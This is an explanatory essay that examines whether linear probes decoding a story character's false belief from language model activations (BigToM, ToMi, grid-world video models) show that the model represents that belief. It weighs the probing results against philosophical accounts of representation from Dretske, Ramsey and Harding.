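# Does Decoding a Character's Belief from a Language Model Show That the Model Represents It?

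## False-belief stories, linear probes and the argument at issue

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to expect them to act accordingly. In the early 2020s, researchers began to ask whether language models have some version of this ability. At first they asked the models questions and scored the answers. Later they also examined the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and found that a very simple classifier can often use them to predict what a character in a story believes, even when the character is mistaken.

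The model may represent the character's belief, but the finding alone does not show that it does. The steps between the finding and that conclusion are easy to overlook, and seeing them requires some knowledge of the stories, the inside of a language model and the classifier.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists test theory of mind with a kind of story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the version that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a child watches a character put an object in one place. Someone then moves the object while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of where the character last saw the object, rather than say where it is now. The character's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child who ignored beliefs and reported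 the object's actual location would also answer correctly.

Language models now do well on such tests. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. By 2026 the best models matched human performance on many theory-of-mind tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). How they do it is less clear. Tomer Ullman took a classic story, in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and made the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn and so has no false belief, yet GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character did. This could mean that the model had only learned the usual pattern of these stories. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from similar failures in GPT-4 in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). When they added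 a line stating that the character could see through the container, GPT-4 answered correctly, which suggests that it had trouble with transparency but could handle the belief. Because answers alone leave much room for such disputes, researchers turned to what happens inside the model.

### Noor and the milk

Much of the research that looks for belief representations inside language models relies on BigToM, a set of stories that Gandhi and colleagues built from a template. The template has a slot for each link in a causal chain: a character's situation, what she wants, what she perceives, what she comes to believe, an event that changes the world, and whether she perceives that event. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence.

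In one of the stories, Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy elsewhere, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two versions that differ only in the last sentence, in which Noor either sees the swap or does not. If she sees it, she correctly believes that the pitcher contains almond milk; otherwise, she still falsely believes that it contains oat milk.

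Gandhi and colleagues produced 200 templates and drew 25 conditions from each, for a total of 5,000 test items. They concentrated on three tasks. Forward belief, the simplest, requires inferring what a character believes from what she perceived. Forward action requires predicting what she will do based on what she perceived. Backward belief requires inferring what she believes from what she does. For example, a pearl diver who goes down to collect an oyster presumably thinks there is a pearl in it. In the control stories, an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap.

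The two endings also help identify models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that failed to register the swap would still correctly answer "oat milk" in the false-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues therefore credited a model with the false-belief version only if it also got the true-belief version right. They estimated that about 3% of the stories contain commonsense errors, and the stories resemble one another in syntax.

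BigToM's items end in a question. For their probing experiments, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) replaced the question with a statement that the pitcher contains either almond milk or oat milk. They also left out the optional sentence that states Noor's initial belief, so her belief is never stated. The two story endings and two statements make four pairs, each with a protagonist label for whether Noor believes the statement and an oracle label for whether it is true in the story.

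| End of the story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

The oracle label depends only on the statement, so almond is true and oat is false whether or not Noor sees the swap. The protagonist label depends on both the statement and the ending, and neither alone predicts it better than chance. The two labels agree only when Noor sees the swap, so a classifier that had learned only what is in the pitcher would get the protagonist label right in exactly half of the rows.

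Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, use the same pairs and labels. (One example in their text has Noor believing in almond milk after missing the swap. That is a slip; she would believe in oat milk.)

### Activations and where they come from

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the "residual stream". Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of components in small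 models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer contains attention heads that operate in parallel. A head takes information from the residual stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. The other parts of a layer work on each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention heads.

Zhu and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the input, which in Noor's story belongs to the statement about the milk. Before the first layer, the vector at that position contains no information about the coworker or what Noor saw. If the vector in a later layer differs between the story's two endings, attention heads must have carried that information from earlier tokens.

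An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and word position. Zhu and colleagues used the activations of single attention heads, which often have only 64 or 128 components. Bortoletto and colleagues used the residual stream because it combines the contributions of all parts of the layer. Probing each head separately requires more classifiers. Llama-2-70B, the largest model Bortoletto and colleagues studied, would need 5,120.

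### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's components. Let *x* be the activation, *w* a list of weights with one weight per component, and *b* a single number, the bias. The probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The product *w · x* multiplies each component by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is "true". A total of zero gives one half. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

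To train a probe, researchers run the model on story–statement pairs whose labels they know and store the activations. They then adjust *w* and *b* to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\,\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs and *y* is 1 for a true label and 0 for a false one. What each prediction adds to the loss ranges from almost nothing, if it is confident and correct, to a great deal, if it is confident and wrong. For each head, Zhu and colleagues trained two probes, one for the protagonist label and one for the oracle label.

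The model stays fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, since probes can be placed at many points in a network without influencing it. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a probe, unlike a thermometer, is trained on the right answers before it is used.

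Because a probe is trained, its accuracy on its own training examples also shows very little. When an activation has at least as many components as there are examples, some set of weights will almost always sort the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. This is a realistic worry, because BigToM's 200 templates yield 800 pairs of the kind in the table, while the probes of Bortoletto and colleagues have up to 16,385 adjustable numbers. Alain and Bengio warn that if a probe fits its training data in this way, its measurements "would be entirely meaningless".

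Researchers should judge a probe by its accuracy on held-out examples, which are not used in training and should be new stories. If a probe is trained on three of Noor's pairs and gets the fourth right, its weights may still work only for stories about baristas and milk. Researchers should also compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% here because half of the labels are true. If they train a probe on each of several hundred heads and report the best, some of its score will be luck unless it is confirmed on further stories.

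A label is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it above chance on examples outside the probe's training set. Researchers have linearly decoded protagonist labels from several language models and, in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), from models that also process video.

### From decoding to representing

The claim that a model represents Noor's belief means that the model has a state about what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, and that this state can differ from the model's state about what is actually there. A model with only the second kind of state would represent the milk but not Noor's belief about it.

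Zhu and colleagues also treat the oracle label as the model's own belief. But the label records what is true in the story, and a model could keep track of this without believing anything. The question about Noor does not depend on this extra assumption.

The move from decoding to representing is often quick. Zhu and colleagues make it within one sentence of their abstract, where the fact that they can decode belief status from activations indicates "the existence of internal representations of self and others' beliefs". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes their result as "meaning that the model keeps the two perspectives apart". Both go on to cite experiments that alter the activations, so neither rests everything on the probe. Still, decoding is where the talk of representation begins. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

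1. A linear probe on the model's activations predicts the protagonist label, above chance, on new stories.
2. The model, and not the probe, did the work of arriving at that label.
3. What the probe reads is the character's belief, and not a correlate, that is, some other property that goes with the belief label in the test stories.
4. The model uses what the probe reads.

Therefore, the model represents the character's belief.

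Only the first premise states the result of a probing experiment. The second is needed because the words of the story already determine all four labels in the table. If an activation preserved enough of those words, a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute Noor's belief from them, and the theory of mind would then be in the classifier. A linear probe is far from powerful, but it does learn from labelled examples, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the evidence that a probe's score can reflect what it memorised in training.

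The third premise could fail even if the second holds. A rule that never mentions belief can give the correct protagonist label in every row of the table. The rule picks the first milk named if the story's last sentence contains "not", and the last milk named otherwise. A model might compute something like this rule, and a probe might decode its output and score perfectly on Noor.

As for the fourth, Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, and that the model's own task is no longer considered once the probe has the model's activations. A probe may therefore find information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a thermometer on an engine's casing can track the engine's heat accurately, though the engine doesn't run on the warmth of its casing. Zhu and colleagues accept the point. After reporting their probing results, they write that it "remains unclear"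 whether the representations contribute to the model's social reasoning. But they already call them representations. They treat use as a further question about something the probe has shown to exist, whereas the argument above makes use one of the conditions for saying that the model represents anything.

That difference is partly about the meaning of "represents". The word appears in the conclusion but in none of the four premises, so even if they are all true, the argument needs an account of what representing is. Someone who thinks that a state represents whatever it carries information about doesn't need the fourth premise. Others think that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and they will want more than the four premises, because the model's state about Noor would also have to be capable of misrepresenting her belief.

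## What the belief-decoding experiments found

The first premise, that a linear probe can predict the protagonist label on new stories, rests on a few experiments. Nearly all the numbers come from two of them. Zhu and colleagues studied two chat models, and Bortoletto and colleagues studied twelve models of very different sizes. A third study, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the method to models that process videos. In earlier work in neuroscience, which Zhu and colleagues cite, Jamali and colleagues found single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that carry information about what others believe.

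All three experiments decoded the protagonist label. In the two that used written stories, it was much harder to decode than the oracle label, and how much harder depended on the model and on the wording of the prompt.

### The attention heads of Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues mainly studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that its developers had tuned to follow instructions. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and the researchers trained their pair of probes on each of the 1,024 heads. They used no stories from the benchmark's test set in this work.

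They also trained a third kind of probe, which predicts both labels at once. Each label can be true or false, so there are four combinations, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. This probe has one set of weights for each combination and picks the combination with the highest weighted sum.

A single division of the examples into a training part and a test part can be lucky. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the training and testing with 100 random divisions and averaged the results. These are the averages for the best head on each label:

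| Label | Chance | Layer of the best head | All stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 14 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Protagonist | 50% | 10 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both together | 25% | 12 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

The best head for the oracle label is wrong in about one case in 45, and the best head for the protagonist label in more than one in five. Accuracy on the protagonist label has a 95% confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2%. This narrow interval covers only the variation between 100 random divisions of the same BigToM stories, so it doesn't show how accurate the probe would be on other kinds of stories.

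The last column matters most for the argument because a probe that had only picked up the oracle label would get every false-belief example wrong. The best protagonist head does nearly as well on false-belief stories as on true-belief ones, so its probe is picking up something other than what is in the pitcher.

Many heads across many layers predict the oracle label accurately, but most heads do no better than guessing on the protagonist label. The ten best heads for the protagonist label are all in layer 10, with average accuracies between 76.5% and 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these heads "implicitly encode the belief status of other agents in a linearly-decodable way".

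The body of the paper gives a slightly higher figure, "over 80%", for the best group of heads. It is probably higher because picking the best of many heads favors those that scored well by chance, and averaging over 100 divisions removes most of that effect.

A similar problem affects Zhu and colleagues' significance test. They tested whether the accuracy of each of the ten best heads was above 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. All ten passed after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the criterion stricter as the number of tests grows. But the correction was for ten tests, and the ten heads were the best of 1,024. With a correction for all 1,024, the weakest of the ten would fail the test, though the best few would still pass. All ten heads are still clearly more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

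The four-way result looks more impressive than the others, since 79.0% is so far above 25%, but it is also easier to misread. The four combinations of labels are the four rows of the table for Noor's story, and two facts identify the row: whether the statement is true in the story and whether Noor saw the swap. If a head encoded those two facts separately, without combining them into what Noor believes, a four-way probe could still pick out the right row. Zhu and colleagues take the result as evidence that single heads jointly encode the beliefs of both agents, but the score is also compatible with heads that encode only the two separate facts.

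On false-belief stories, Mistral's own answers are much less accurate than the probe's. When Zhu and colleagues asked the model directly what the character believes, offering two options, it answered correctly in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief stories. In most of the false-belief stories, it answered as if the character knew about an event she had missed. The best protagonist probe is right on 76.2% of the false-belief examples. The accuracies alone don't show whether the model has the information and fails to use it when it answers, or whether the probe, which learned from correct labels, combines information in a way that the model never does.

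### A second model, two more tasks and another set of stories

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a chat model of the same size from another developer. They present the results as heat maps, with one coloured cell per head, and don't list accuracies for the best heads. As in Mistral, linear probes can decode both labels from some heads, and the oracle label is easier to decode.

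Zhu and colleagues also probed both models on the other two BigToM tasks. For forward action, they replaced the statement about the milk with one about what the character will do. For backward belief, they kept the statement about the milk and added the character's next action to the story. In Mistral, heads that gave accurate probes on one task tended to do so on the others, and the probes' weights pointed in similar directions. They suggest that the heads contain a belief representation that serves all three tasks, because each requires working out what the character believes. This is a reasonable guess, but the stories for the three tasks come from the same templates and share most of their sentences, so some feature of the templates could also explain the similarities.

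When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer of 256 units, accuracy rose overall. They infer that some heads encode belief information in a more complex form. But a stronger classifier can compute more of the answer itself, so the increase is weaker evidence about the model than the linear scores.

Testing on a different set of stories is a better check on the templates. ToMi, an older benchmark, uses short, numbered sentences to report who enters a room, who leaves and who moves what. In the example that Zhu and colleagues print, Evelyn and Owen enter a cellar with a belt in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The statement to judge is "Look for the belt in the bathtub", which would be right for Evelyn, who missed the move, and wrong for Owen. The printed statement doesn't include the name of the person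 looking, so the model gets no explicit cue about whose perspective counts.

The results resembled those on BigToM despite the difference in style. Most heads predicted the oracle label accurately, and a few in the middle layers also predicted the protagonist's belief. For Mistral, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the heads' four-way accuracies on the two benchmarks, so largely the same heads did well on both.

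This makes it less likely that the findings are a quirk of BigToM. But the researchers trained new probes on ToMi, so the correlation is about where in the model the label can be decoded. It doesn't show that a probe trained on stories like Noor's would classify stories like Evelyn's correctly. That would require the probes for the two benchmarks to use much the same direction, but Zhu and colleagues report that the directions were only moderately similar, and less similar than those for the different tasks within BigToM.

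### Twelve models of different sizes

Mistral and DeepSeek are both chat models with seven billion parameters, so comparing them can't show whether size or tuning makes a difference. Bortoletto and colleagues chose two families that vary in both. They used Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. A base model has learned only to predict text. Meta made the chat versions by training the base models further, first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then on human judgements of which responses are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They also used six models from Pythia, a family whose training data are public. Five were base models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth was a 6.9-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning only.

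They trained one probe per layer and label, again at the last token. The smallest model has 6 layers and the largest 80. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they used a single random seed, so they give no estimate of how much their results would vary from run to run.

Accuracy on the oracle label quickly approached 100% across the layers in all twelve models, and even Pythia-70M reached 95%. Accuracy on the protagonist label varied much more. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached about 80%, while Pythia-12B, a base model of similar size, reached only about 60%, which is barely above chance. Size therefore explains only part of the variation. Bortoletto and colleagues think the gap between these two models is probably because Llama-2 trained on nearly seven times as much text.

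Within each family, the best accuracy rose with size. Bortoletto and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve fitted the base models, with each doubling of size raising accuracy by about the same amount. A straight line fitted the Llama-2 chat models better. The fits are very close, but each Llama-2 curve is based on only three models. Almost any steady increase over three points will fit some simple curve well, so the results are better evidence that accuracy rises with size than of the exact shape of that rise.

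Fine-tuning had a larger effect than size in the smaller models. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored up to 29 points higher than the base version and also did better than the 13-billion-parameter base model. The chat version of Llama-2-70B was only marginally better than its base version. Perhaps the largest model already had what fine-tuning gave the smaller ones. Chat models have also had much more training in judging whether statements are right, which may matter because the probing examples end in a statement to judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

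Bortoletto and colleagues report a corresponding gain of up to 26 points for the fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B. They say this brings it about level with Pythia-12B, which scores about 60%. If both figures concern the same probes, the base version started at about 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and much of the gain would only bring it up to chance.

In the early layers of all the models, the protagonist probes scored below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probes fit accidental features of the training examples within the first few steps. When they cut probe training on Llama-2-7B-chat from 1,000 steps to fewer than ten, the scores returned to chance. They met the same problem when they reproduced Zhu and colleagues' earlier study, and found that its code raises every score below 50% to exactly 50%. Some of the many Mistral heads "at chance"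 may therefore have been below it, though the adjustment doesn't affect the heads that did well.

Overfitting alone, however, should lower a probe's accuracy only to 50%. A score reliably below that suggests that the test examples were related to the training examples, perhaps because pairs from the same story were in both sets. Two of Noor's four pairs are labelled true and two false, so if three are in the training set, two of those three have the opposite label from the fourth. A probe that had learned only "in stories about Noor, the label is usually false" would then get the fourth pair wrong. If this is the explanation, it doesn't cast doubt on the high scores in later layers, because this kind of overlap lowers accuracy.

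In the residual stream, the oracle label was generally decodable from the first layers, and the protagonist label became decodable in the intermediate ones. The order looks reversed in Mistral's individual heads, where the best heads for the protagonist label are in layer 10 and the best for the oracle label are in layers 13 to 15. Both results can be right, because a head's activation shows only that head's contribution, while the residual stream combines the contributions of all the heads. A label may also first become decodable in a different layer from the one with its best head.

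Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs improve with size and fine-tuning. Probes on larger models also have more weights to adjust, so the researchers checked whether the probes could fit randomly permuted labels and whether smaller probes, restricted to the main directions of variation in the activations, would do as well. They conclude from both checks that the probes' accuracies reflect real structure.

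### Changing the prompt without changing the story

If a model represents what Noor believes, changing the prompt without changing her situation shouldn't much affect how accurately her belief can be decoded. Bortoletto and colleagues tested this with four variations of the original prompt, two they expected to lower accuracy and two they expected to raise it.

| Variation | What they changed | Expected effect on accuracy | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
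|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Put ten random tokens before the statement | Lower | Generally lower |
| Misleading | Added a second statement, taken from another story | Lower | Lower in all models |
| Time specification | Said that the statement refers to the end of the story | Higher | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | Stated what the character believed at first | Higher | Higher |

The time is specified because the truth of a statement can change during a story. For example, "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the beginning of Noor's story and false at the end. If this ambiguity had been limiting the probes' accuracy, removing it should have raised their accuracy. It didn't, which surprised the researchers.

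The oracle probes' accuracy stayed high under all four variations, and the misleading prompt lowered it only to around 95%. That prompt is arguably a harder task and not a neutral rewording, because the activation at the last token has to reflect one of the two statements after the story, and it isn't obvious which. But the oracle probes stayed accurate despite the same difficulty, so the confusing format can't be the only reason accuracy dropped on the protagonist label.

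Random tokens are the more telling case because they have no bearing on what Noor knows. A person who heard a few nonsense syllables before the statement would give the same verdict. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of others' beliefs are "brittle". If that is right, the state the probe reads is at best an unreliable record of the character's belief. The results also fit a sceptic's view that the probe never found a belief representation and relied instead on some feature of the wording that extra tokens disturb.

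The one variation that helped is also ambiguous. The added sentence states that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. In the false-belief version, she still believes this at the end, so the text now contains the correct answer, and the statement about oat milk repeats its words. This overlap could raise a probe's score even if the model got no better at working out beliefs. In the true-belief version, the added sentence is out of date by the end, so matching words would give the wrong answer. Separate scores for the two versions would make the improvement easier to interpret.

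### Video models in a grid world

Written stories usually state what a character did or did not see. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* reports an attempt to build this into the scene instead. Its stories take place on a map of 10 by 7 squares with three rooms and two characters. When a character closes a door, she can no longer see what happens on the other side. The researchers varied the map, the starting positions, the directions the characters face and the order of their movements to create 1,296 short videos with matching text, half of them true-belief stories and half false-belief.

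They probed two models that take video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. As in the Mistral study, they trained a linear probe on every attention head at the last token. They used 148 of the stories, three quarters for training and the rest for validation.

In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads predicted the protagonist label accurately from the middle layers to the last, but not in the initial layers. The researchers single out one head in layer 28 as especially sensitive to belief. The information was much more widespread than in Mistral, where the useful heads were few and clustered around layer 10. The researchers suggest that the scenes are so simple that the belief passes easily to the final layers.

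Their labels, however, differ from those in the table for Noor's story, so the results aren't directly comparable. They paired a story with a correct or incorrect belief, but also varied whether the video showed everything or only what the character could perceive. A "true" label means that both the viewpoint and the belief are right, while a "false" label can mean that either one is wrong. These labels suit their purpose of finding heads that are sensitive to both, but a probe can sometimes get the label right by detecting which kind of video the model received. High accuracy here is therefore weaker evidence about belief than the same accuracy would be with Noor's four pairs, where the model always receives the whole story.

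The gap between the probes and the models' answers is wider than in Mistral. Given both video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video answered questions about the characters' beliefs correctly for both versions of a story in only 0.8% of cases, and Qwen2-VL did so in 23.6%. The researchers see this as a reason to prefer probing, since a model may "understand" a situation and still answer badly because of the prompt or because it misperceives the scene. This argument works only if the probe measures the model's understanding, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

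### Newer, larger and reasoning models

None of the models in these experiments is close to the strongest models of 2026. The text models all date from 2023 or shortly after, and only the two 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models were large for their time. A limited search in October 2026 found no newer study that trains a linear probe to predict a story character's belief from the activations of a larger model or of a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from the same month, covers only Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues in its discussion of how models represent characters' beliefs.

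Several recent studies address related questions. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used BigToM stories and a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, but they probed for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning or perceiving emotion, rather than for the character's beliefs.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 decode "belief" in a different sense of the word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) concerns sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden state an observer has to infer from the symbols it produces. The "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B and did better than control probes with shuffled targets. A probe trained on one version of a process also worked on similar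 versions, but poorly on dissimilar ones. The result shows that a recent model can carry linearly decodable probabilities, but the sequences contain no characters with beliefs, so the experiment didn't test whether the model tracks a character's mistake.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), the beliefs are probabilities that an assistant should revise after each round of feedback. In fine-tuned models, probes could decode the assistant's earlier estimate, the revision and the new estimate from about layers 15 to 25 onwards. The researchers say they can't tell from the probes whether the models use these quantities when making predictions.

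The recent study closest in subject matter is Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). They swapped parts of activations between inputs, rather than using belief probes, in models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. They first tested how well models of different sizes attribute beliefs. In a typical item, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, and the model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is.

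Three models with about three billion parameters failed the test, and three with about seven billion passed it. Varying the order of events revealed the failures. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right colour 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter whom Carol saw acted first or last, so it was partly repeating the most recent colour. The larger models did well in either order. These results come from the models' answers, not from probes, and the items are much simpler than BigToM's stories. Still, the results agree with Bortoletto and colleagues' finding that model size matters. They also show that newer models can pass a controlled test of this kind at about the size of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which mostly failed BigToM's false-belief questions.

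Steele and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which made no errors. They could examine only those models' answers, because the developers don't release the weights. For the same reason, no one outside the companies can probe the strongest current models.

Reasoning models would also need a different design. In the existing experiments, the model reads a story and a statement, and researchers take its activation before it writes anything. A reasoning model might write that Noor missed the swap and so still expects oat milk. A probe could then decode her belief from any later activation simply because the text now states it, as the initial-belief prompt does. To learn whether the model had already worked out the belief, researchers would have to probe it at the end of the story, before it writes any reasoning, and compare the result with what it then writes.

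## What representing requires beyond carrying information

The rings in a tree's trunk carry information about its age, because a tree usually adds one ring a year. Many philosophers nevertheless deny that the rings represent the tree's age. The tree doesn't use the number of rings for anything, and the rings can't misrepresent its age. If a tree skips a ring in a drought and someone who counts the rings gets its age wrong, the mistake is in that person's inference.

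A belief probe that works on new stories shows that a model's activations at least carry information, as the rings do, since someone with the right weights can read off what Noor believes. Philosophers who think that representing takes more than this have mostly also required that the system use the state and that the state can be wrong.

### Dretske's doorbell

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build an account of the mind from the kind of information that tree rings carry. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes physical correlation as the most popular starting point for explaining how a physical system could represent anything. Beliefs are often false, and this approach has difficulty explaining how, because information in this strict sense can't be false. Spots on a child's face mean measles only if the child has measles. If she has an allergy instead, the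 spots don't mean measles, even if the doctor thinks they do.

Probing experiments rely on a looser, statistical sense, in which an activation carries information about Noor's belief if one answer is more probable than the other given the activation. This still doesn't explain how the activation could misrepresent her belief, because a correlation that fails in a fifth of cases is imperfect but not mistaken in those cases.

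Dretske explained misrepresentation by appealing to functions. Feser (2010) illustrates the idea in a blog post with Dretske's example of a doorbell. If a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring doesn't carry the information that someone has pressed the button, because nobody has. People still count the ring as meaning that someone has, because a doorbell's function is to signal this, so they can call it a false alarm. A doorbell gets its function from the people who use it, but Dretske thought that some brain states acquire theirs without an interpreter, when learning gives them the function of carrying certain information. Such a state is about whatever it developed to carry information about, even when it misrepresents it.

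Philosophers call theories of this kind teleological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that they usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. For a language model, the obvious counterpart to natural selection is training. If tracking characters' beliefs helped a model predict the next word in stories, training would have strengthened any state that tracked them, and tracking them would be that state's function. But this is a claim about the model's history, and a probe measures only the finished model.

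### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey thinks philosophers have worried too much about what representations are about and too little about what makes something a representation at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he sets what he calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who says that a physical state represents something to explain how the state serves as a representation in its system. Ward (2026) restates the point by separating the question of what makes a state function as a representation from the question of what it represents if it does.

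Ramsey's main target is what he calls the receptor notion, according to which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi (2018) lists cases to which Ramsey thinks this notion applies: cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism with which a Venus flytrap detects prey. An insect sets off the mechanism, and the trap closes. One can describe this without saying that anything in the plant represents an insect. Ramsey would call the mechanism a relay, because it responds to one thing and brings about another. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak writes that, on Ramsey's view, scientists could replace most talk of representations with talk of relays or dispositions and carry on much as before.

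Ramsey's book dates from 2007, but his objection applies quite directly to language models. The theories he criticises include those based on connectionist models, the earlier artificial neural networks from which language models descend. Suppose that an activation in Mistral responds to the sentence saying that Noor did not see the swap, and that it makes "oat milk" a more probable answer. For Ramsey, this would not be enough to make the activation a representation, because the flytrap's mechanism also carries information and has an effect.

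He does accept some internal states as representations, chiefly the parts of an internal model or simulation. If a system works out what will happen by running a model of a situation, parts of the model stand in for parts of the situation. A state that stood in for Noor's belief in this way would lead the language model to predict many of the belief's consequences, such as Noor serving the drink, calling it an oat-milk cappuccino, and being surprised if she tastes almonds. A state that only raised the probability of one word after one kind of question would be much closer to a relay. The line between them isn't sharp, since a relay with enough varied effects begins to look like a stand-in. But experimenters can look for whether the same state affects many different predictions about the character in the appropriate ways.

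### Harding's three conditions and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions for representation that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. Harding divides a model at a chosen layer. The layers below produce the activations, and the layers above use them to produce the output. The activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

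A probe is enough to test whether the information is there. Let *x* be the activation and *y* the label. Entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and a label that is true half the time has an entropy of one bit. The information that *x* carries about *y* is the amount by which knowing *x* reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(y;x) = H(y) - H(y \mid x) \;\geq\; H(y) - L$$

Here *L* is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new examples, with logarithms to base 2. The uncertainty that remains once *x* is known can't exceed this loss, so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. Accuracy alone gives a similar guarantee. The best probe for the protagonist label in Mistral is right 78.3% of the time, so the activations carry at least about a quarter of a bit about that label. The best oracle probe is right 97.8% of the time, which guarantees at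 least about 0.85 bits. A better probe might find more in either case.

To test for use, Harding would remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways in which those layers might plausibly do so. If *a* is the change made to the activation and *g* is any successful probe of this kind, the change counts as removing information only if

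$$H(g(a(x))) > H(g(x))$$

In other words, every such probe must become less certain of its answer. Harding calls this "ablating" the information.

The change must also leave other information nearly intact, because activations carry information about many properties at once. In Noor's case, an edit that degraded the information about her belief might also degrade the information about what is in the pitcher. If the model then did worse at predicting Noor's actions, the experimenter couldn't tell which loss was responsible. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties and checking that their outputs hardly change. No one can check every property, so the evidence comes in degrees. Harding accepts this and adds that if experimenters can't separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

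Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting it. Suppose BERT, an earlier language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing the results of probes for other properties. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. Harding distinguishes this from a case in which the activations carry no information about parts of speech. BERT would then not represent the word as either a noun or a verb, so there would be no misrepresentation to correct.

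Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. How they relate to teleological theories is also unsettled. Learning seems to be what gives a model's states their functions, but developers train a model in several stages with different aims, and Harding thinks it unclear whether a model's adaptation to the examples in its prompt also counts as learning of this kind.

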